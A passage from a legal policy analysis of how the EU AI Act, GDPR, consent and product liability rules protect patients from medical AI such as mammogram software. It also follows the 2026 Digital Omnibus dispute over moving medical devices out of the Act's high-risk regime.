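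They are right in their first criticism, that deployers must list risks but need not judge whether those risks are acceptable or preventable. Deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not stop them from using the system even if the results are bad.

They also objected that the duty covers only the first use. This is partly right, because a deployer must also update the information, but only if the deployer itself considers it out of date.

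Finally, they found it unclear whether Article 27 binds private healthcare providers. It covers public bodies and private entities that provide public services, and whether a private hospital provides a public service varies between member states. This later, more cautious position is better than that of the Health Action International fact sheet, which stated that most deployers in many European health systems would escape the duty because they are private.

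All three criticisms depend on the assessment applying to AI medical devices, and their summary table lists it among the duties for those devices. But Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning those in Annex III. The mammogram software is high-risk under Article 6(1), so even a public hospital can start using it without assessing its effect on patients' rights. The gap is therefore wider than their 2024 paper states. Their point about private care matters mainly for emergency triage and the other health uses in Annex III.

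Enforcement is uncertain even where Article 27 applies. The list of breaches that can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover includes the deployer duties in Article 26, but not Article 27 or Article 86. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches of those two articles. They also decide whether and to what extent public authorities can be fined.

### What the hospital must do

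The device rules mainly bind manufacturers, but Article 26 of the AI Act also binds hospitals as deployers. This article applies to every high-risk system, including devices, and the Commission cannot limit it through the delegated acts planned for overlapping requirements.

The hospital must use the mammogram software according to its instructions and assign competent, trained staff with the authority to oversee it. If the company has validated the software only for women under 70, the hospital can't ignore that limit. The hospital must also monitor how the software performs and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities, but Article 26 does not require it to inform the patient.

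The patient may also lose the best evidence of what the software did. Hospitals must keep the software's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. In the example, another doctor finds the tumour after a year, so the logs could be deleted before the patient has any reason to ask for them. National rules on medical records may require longer storage.

Article 26 gives little help to a radiologist deciding whether to trust software that has cleared an image. Van Kolfschooten told ICT&Health that the Act gives no detailed guidance on when clinicians should rely on AI, when they should challenge it and how they should discuss it with patients. The text supports her, since Article 26 lets hospitals decide how to organise human oversight within the provider's instructions. She expects the answers to come from clinical guidelines, professional standards and experience.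 That is sensible, because a rule for reading mammograms would not suit an insulin pump. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Article 26, but these will cover every sector.

### How far other laws fill the gap

Outside the AI Act, the most obvious protection for patients is informed consent, which all member states recognise and which van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot mention. It requires doctors to give patients enough information to decide whether to go ahead with treatment. If an AI result is the main reason for recommending surgery, there is a strong case for telling the patient so. The case is weaker for software that helps read a routine image such as a mammogram, because the patient agreed to the scan and may have had no separate choice about how the hospital would read it.

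Consent also requires that someone be able to give the patient an explanation. In *From Bench to Bedside*, a proposal for governing medical AI throughout its life cycle, Solaiman (2025) observes that a patient can ask a doctor to justify a recommendation, but even computer scientists may struggle to say why an AI system made one. The patient could still learn what the software is for and how often it errs, which may be more useful than knowing how it works internally. In her Charter preprint, van Kolfschooten also questions whether, in practice, patients can refuse AI and still get high-quality care.

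Data protection law may go further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Van Kolfschooten (2024) examined this right in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* because neither traditional patients' rights nor the AI Act contains one like it. She believes it could give patients enforceable protection if it is read with health in mind. In the mammogram case, however, the decision may not count as based "solely" on automated processing, because a radiologist also looked at the image. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same applies where a radiologist merely confirms the software's result, but she would have to prove that this is what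 happened.

The GDPR helps more with the missing rights assessment. A hospital that processes health data on a large scale must carry out a data protection impact assessment, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the hospital to use the provider's information when doing so. The assessment must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which comes close to the judgement that van Kolfschooten finds missing from Article 27. But it focuses on data processing, so it could leave out a radiologist's habit of trusting the software.

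National patients' rights laws cover access to care, privacy, information, autonomy and remedies. Van Kolfschooten identified fourteen core rights that all member states recognise in some form, but their content differs between countries. She argues that the AI Act restricts what member states can add, because it harmonises the rules for AI across the EU. This limits national rules on products more than it limits a duty on doctors to inform their patients, since member states remain responsible for organising healthcare.

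The patient could seek compensation for her injury under product liability law. Van Kolfschooten told ICT&Health that patients find it extremely difficult to identify who is legally responsible and to prove what caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, partly addresses these problems. It includes software and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, although the patient must still show that the defect or link is likely. The directive does not help someone who suffered no injury but never learned that AI had influenced her care.

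### Her proposed remedies

Van Kolfschooten's earliest proposals, made in 2023, were modest. She called for public summaries of clinical evaluations for class IIa and IIb devices, and for a link between the EU's device and AI databases. The summaries would directly help the 72-year-old patient if they gave results by age.

In 2024, Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot asked the Commission's AI Office and the Artificial Intelligence Board to define the Act's key concepts as they relate to health, to write sector guidelines with clinicians and patients, and to make the fundamental rights impact assessment cover all uses in healthcare. They hoped to achieve this through guidelines, codes of practice and standards. The last request would require an amendment, because guidelines cannot extend Article 27 to devices that its text leaves out.

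In her June 2024 slides, van Kolfschooten raised bolder options as questions for discussion, including an EU Medical AI Act, changes to the MDR, "Good AI" labels and minimum accuracy percentages. A minimum percentage would protect older women only if it applied to their results separately, because a system can be accurate on average and still perform poorly for one group.

Her most ambitious proposal is the Charter of Digital Patients' Rights. It would bring the fourteen core rights together and add five:

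- not to be subject to automated medical decision-making
- meaningful human contact
- mental privacy, meaning control over one's brain data
- digital health literacy
- access to new healthcare technologies

The first, a right to refuse AI, would change the most for the mammogram patient. In the version van Kolfschooten takes from the ethicists Ploug and Holm, patients could in some circumstances refuse even AI that only assists a doctor, and still receive a less automated alternative. A hospital would need enough radiologists to offer one. Where radiologists are scarce, patients who refuse might wait longer, and in cancer screening that delay may leave the right with little value.

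Van Kolfschooten would like the Charter to become a binding regulation in the long run, but considers a non-binding Council recommendation more realistic for now. Courts could use the recommendation to interpret existing rights, but a patient could not sue on the basis of it alone. It would apply to member states only when they implement EU law.

A smaller change, extending Articles 26(11) and 86 to medical devices, would meet some of the same needs. The hospital would have to tell the patient about the software and, where its output led to a significant decision, explain its role. Legislators had an opportunity in July 2026, when they amended Article 27 through the Digital Omnibus. They made it easier to reuse data protection assessments and fill in the template, but did not change the article's scope.

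## Should medical AI stay under the AI Act's high-risk rules?

The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices do not apply yet, and in 2026 the EU came close to removing most of them. Van Kolfschooten campaigned against the change, which failed in July, but a second bill could still enact it.

### Two proposals from one Commission

On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates Key implications for MedTech* (2025), the changes relevant to device makers included later dates for those rules and wider use of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. The Commission left medical devices under the high-risk rules.

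Four weeks later, on 16 December, the European Commission published its device reform proposal, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which mostly concerns the ordinary regulation of devices. Parliament and nine member states, including France and Germany, had asked for reform. In the proposal, the Commission summarised an evaluation which found that the MDR and IVDR had made devices safer, but at "high and often disproportionate" cost. Article 4 also amends the AI Act by moving the two device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B.

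According to Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One*, the Commission's digital department wrote the Omnibus and its health department wrote the device reform. The digital department was trying to make the AI Act's high-risk rules easier for device makers to follow, while the health department proposed to stop applying them to devices. The evaluation doesn't help to choose between the two approaches, because it measured the costs of the device rules, not those of the AI Act.

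### What moving to Section B would change

Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, as the European Union amended it in July 2026, very little of the Act applies to high-risk AI in Section B products. The classification rule in Article 6(1) still applies, so the product keeps its "high-risk" label. So do a new article on testing and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and deal with transition and review. For the mammogram software, the difference would look like this:

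| | Section A (current law) | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk" label | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements on data, logging, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 9–15) | Apply directly from August 2028 | Apply only if the device rules repeat them |
| Hospital's duties to assign trained staff, monitor the software and suspend its use (Article 26) | Apply directly from August 2028 | Do not apply |
| Complaint to an authority (Article 85) | Open to anyone | Not available |
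| AI Act sandboxes (Articles 57–59) | Available | Available only as far as the device rules include the AI requirements |

The MDR would still apply in full. The company would need clinical evidence and a certificate from a notified body before its software could reach patients.

In an April 2026 review, van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu argued that such reforms would separate the high-risk classification from the safeguards "that give it regulatory meaning". That correctly describes Article 2(2). A hospital that read "high-risk AI" in a product's documents might assume that someone had examined the training data for bias, even though the AI Act did not require this.

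The high-risk label would serve only to identify products whose sector rules should contain AI requirements. The EU already uses this arrangement for civil aviation, where the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. Section B therefore still provides for AI rules, but the protection depends on what the Commission later writes.

### The March 2026 vote

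Early in 2026, members of the European Parliament brought the health department's idea into the Omnibus. Compromise amendments from the internal market and civil liberties committees would have deleted Section A and put medical devices in Section B.

On 24 March, van Kolfschooten published a brief against the amendments with Barry Solaiman, affiliated with Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, and Daria Onitiu, who studies technology regulation at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. The brief, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, gives four reasons for keeping devices under the high-risk rules. Two days later, Parliament nevertheless adopted a position that included the move to Section B, which IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* lists as Amendment 44.

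The manufacturers' association MedTech Europe welcomed the vote. Its digital health director, Olbrechts (2026), made the fullest case for the other side in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*.

### Four reasons and the replies to them

Hospitals already use medical AI, so van Kolfschooten and her co-authors wanted the safeguards to apply immediately. Keeping devices in Section A could not achieve that, because the high-risk duties for devices were not due to start until August 2027, and Parliament voted in the same position to postpone them to August 2028. It would still have given the duties a fixed date, while moving devices out of Section A left the date uncertain. The industry partly agreed with the critics. Olbrechts accepted that there could be a period in which neither set of rules clearly applied, and wrote, "We share that concern." He proposed that the Commission quickly write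 AI requirements into Annex I of the device rules, with clear dates.

They also argued that device law tests whether a product is safe and performs as intended, but does not fully deal with biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results between groups of patients. Olbrechts answered that the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device. He gave the example of pathology software for detecting cancer, whose manufacturer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. He argued that a separate procedure for the AI component would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check".

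But the AI Act combines both sets of requirements in one assessment, so the legislators had already avoided the burden Olbrechts objected to. He wanted the device rules to include the Act's additional checks, such as those on training data. The two sides therefore disagreed more about which law should set the requirements, and from when, than about what manufacturers should have to prove about their AI devices.

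Van Kolfschooten and her co-authors were most convincing about hospitals, whose duties come from Article 26 of the AI Act rather than the device rules. Olbrechts proposed that Annex I of the device rules should reflect Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, and Article 26 is in Section 3. But Annex I sets requirements for products, so it is a poor place for a rule that a hospital must monitor its software or stop using it when a risk appears. Olbrechts did not explain how that would work.

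Van Kolfschooten and her colleagues overstated one part of this argument. They wrote that without the AI Act's duties, clinicians would lack clear guidance on when to rely on AI and when to question it. But Article 26 does not give clinicians that guidance either, as van Kolfschooten acknowledged in August. Clinicians would probably lose information about the product instead. Palmieri and Nolte point out that instructions written for the MDR usually cover a device's purpose and performance, but not how uncertain its output is or how its accuracy may decline over time.

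Finally, the three researchers denied that the change would simplify the law, because each sector would have to reintroduce AI safeguards in its own way. Freyer and colleagues viewed the move more favourably, writing that it "could structurally reduce direct dual application". Their group includes a Philips employee and a lawyer at Axon Lawyers as well as academics in Dresden, so some of them work for or with an industry that would gain from lighter rules. Their point is still sound, because a company that makes only medical devices would eventually have one main law to follow instead of two.

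Companies would benefit only after the Commission had finished rewriting the device rules. Until then they would be designing products without knowing the requirements, and Palmieri and Nolte warn that late additions could force costly redesigns. Palmieri and Nolte also expect companies that have already invested in bias checks to face competitors that do the minimum. A company that sells AI in several sectors could have more work following different rules in each than following a single Act.

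Freyer and colleagues did not estimate the savings from the move, and van Kolfschooten and her co-authors cited no evidence for their claim that legal uncertainty could slow hospitals' adoption of AI.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) sided with the researchers, asking legislators to delete the change to Annex I from the device reform and leave the current regime in place. It noted that Article 8(2) of the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine their paperwork, and it preferred more guidance to another change in the law. Its support for the hospital duties that the Annex I change would remove carries some weight, because its members would work under them.

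### Were equivalent duties guaranteed?

Olbrechts wrote that Parliament's amendments had left human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging "intact", but van Kolfschooten and her co-authors wrote that devices would no longer face meaningful high-risk obligations under the same amendments.

Article 2(2) strongly supports her position. Once a product law is in Section B, Articles 9 to 15 stop applying directly to its products, and a manufacturer has the same duties only if another binding text contains them. No such text existed for medical devices. Palmieri and Nolte explained that the Commission's device reform would allow it to bring requirements back through later acts, but it had not proposed any. The brief made the same objection to Parliament's amendments, which left the timing and content of the new safeguards to delegated acts and standards.

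As a remedy, Olbrechts himself urged the Commission to write the duties down quickly, which would not have been necessary if Parliament had already secured them. He was right that Parliament did not intend to abolish the safeguards, but manufacturers have to comply with the law in force, and that law would not have included the AI requirements.

Legislators later wrote a firmer guarantee for machinery. In the final Omnibus, they moved the machinery law to Section B but required the Commission to add the AI Act's main requirements to it by delegated act. These additions must also reflect the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until separate standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those developed for the AI Act.

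A similar clause for medical devices would have resolved most of van Kolfschooten's objection about timing. Her objection about hospitals would have remained, because the list of provisions for machinery leaves out Article 26. That omission may matter little in a factory with its own safety rules, but in a hospital the person at risk is usually a patient who has no say in how staff use the software.

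### The July compromise

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept devices in Section A. MedTech Europe wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that this was "not the outcome" it had sought, and that industrial AI had won an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany. Parliament had voted in March to move devices out of Section A but gave this up during the negotiations, so Freyer and colleagues' statement that Parliament and the Council rejected the move is true only of the final law.

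The legislators adopted the Omnibus in July. It postpones the high-risk duties for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted a conditional start, as Taylor Wessing explains, but the legislators chose fixed dates. A fixed date gives patients more certainty, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

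The legislators added Article 2(13) to reduce duplication. It is the basis for the delegated acts due by 2 August 2027, which can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 only if product law gives equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must also specify which AI systems are covered, which duties are limited and on what terms.

Both the July text and the plan Parliament preferred in March, which would have put devices in Section B, depend on delegated acts from the Commission. Under the March plan, devices would have had no AI-specific duties until the Commission acted, so patients would have borne the risk of a delay. Under the July text, devices will have all of those duties from August 2028 unless the Commission acts, so a delay would instead burden manufacturers, who would have to comply with both laws in full.

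That allocation seems better because manufacturers can prepare for known duties and lobby for relief, while patients have no practical way to find out that a safeguard is missing. Freyer and colleagues are right that relief for manufacturers "is not automatic", but that also protects patients.

Under Article 2(13), product law must offer equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". Because of the word "or", the Commission might limit a duty on the ground that device law protects safety equally well, even if it does less against discrimination. The second condition should prevent this, provided the Commission counts fundamental rights as part of the overall level of protection.

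Van Kolfschooten told ICT&Health in August 2026 that it was "positive for patients" that the earlier plan had failed, and that the final text struck "a much better balance". She accepted targeted limits on duplicated duties and some time for organisations to prepare, but not a long delay. The outcome meets the main request in her brief, but not her demand for safeguards that apply now.

### The second attempt

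The Omnibus did not end the dispute, because the Commission's device reform proposal was still before Parliament and the Council. In June, MedTech Europe (2026) repeated its preference for putting AI requirements in the device rules. On 30 September, as EU health ministers met in Dublin, the German association TÜV-Verband warned that the device reform could be used to quietly remove medical devices from the AI Act. It called this a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit) in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

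Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband criticised the vote the same day, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

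These accounts suggest that the committee supported some form of exemption from the AI Act for medical devices, but they do not establish that it accepted the Commission's change to Annex I unaltered. A move to Section B with a binding deadline for equivalent requirements, as for machinery, would be far less risky for patients than the Commission's version. To protect patients, the text would also need to specify what happens to the hospital duties.

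The TÜV-Verband represents testing organisations that earn money from independent assessments, so it has a direct interest in opposing a reduction in checks. Its objection to the AI Act exemption still deserves consideration, because van Kolfschooten and CPME, who do not sell such assessments, reached a similar view.

The committee's position does not change the law. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the exemption would survive only if both reversed a choice they made in July. Freyer and colleagues, who finished their analysis before the vote, expected adoption in 2027 or 2028. They thought the reform might fail, follow the Omnibus or change substantially.

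If the exemption took effect before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would never apply directly to medical devices, and the July compromise could become irrelevant for them. The Commission must decide by August 2027 which of those requirements to limit for products in Section A, even though its own device reform would remove medical devices from that section. A manufacturer now collecting evidence about its training data cannot be sure that a notified body will ever have to ask for it.
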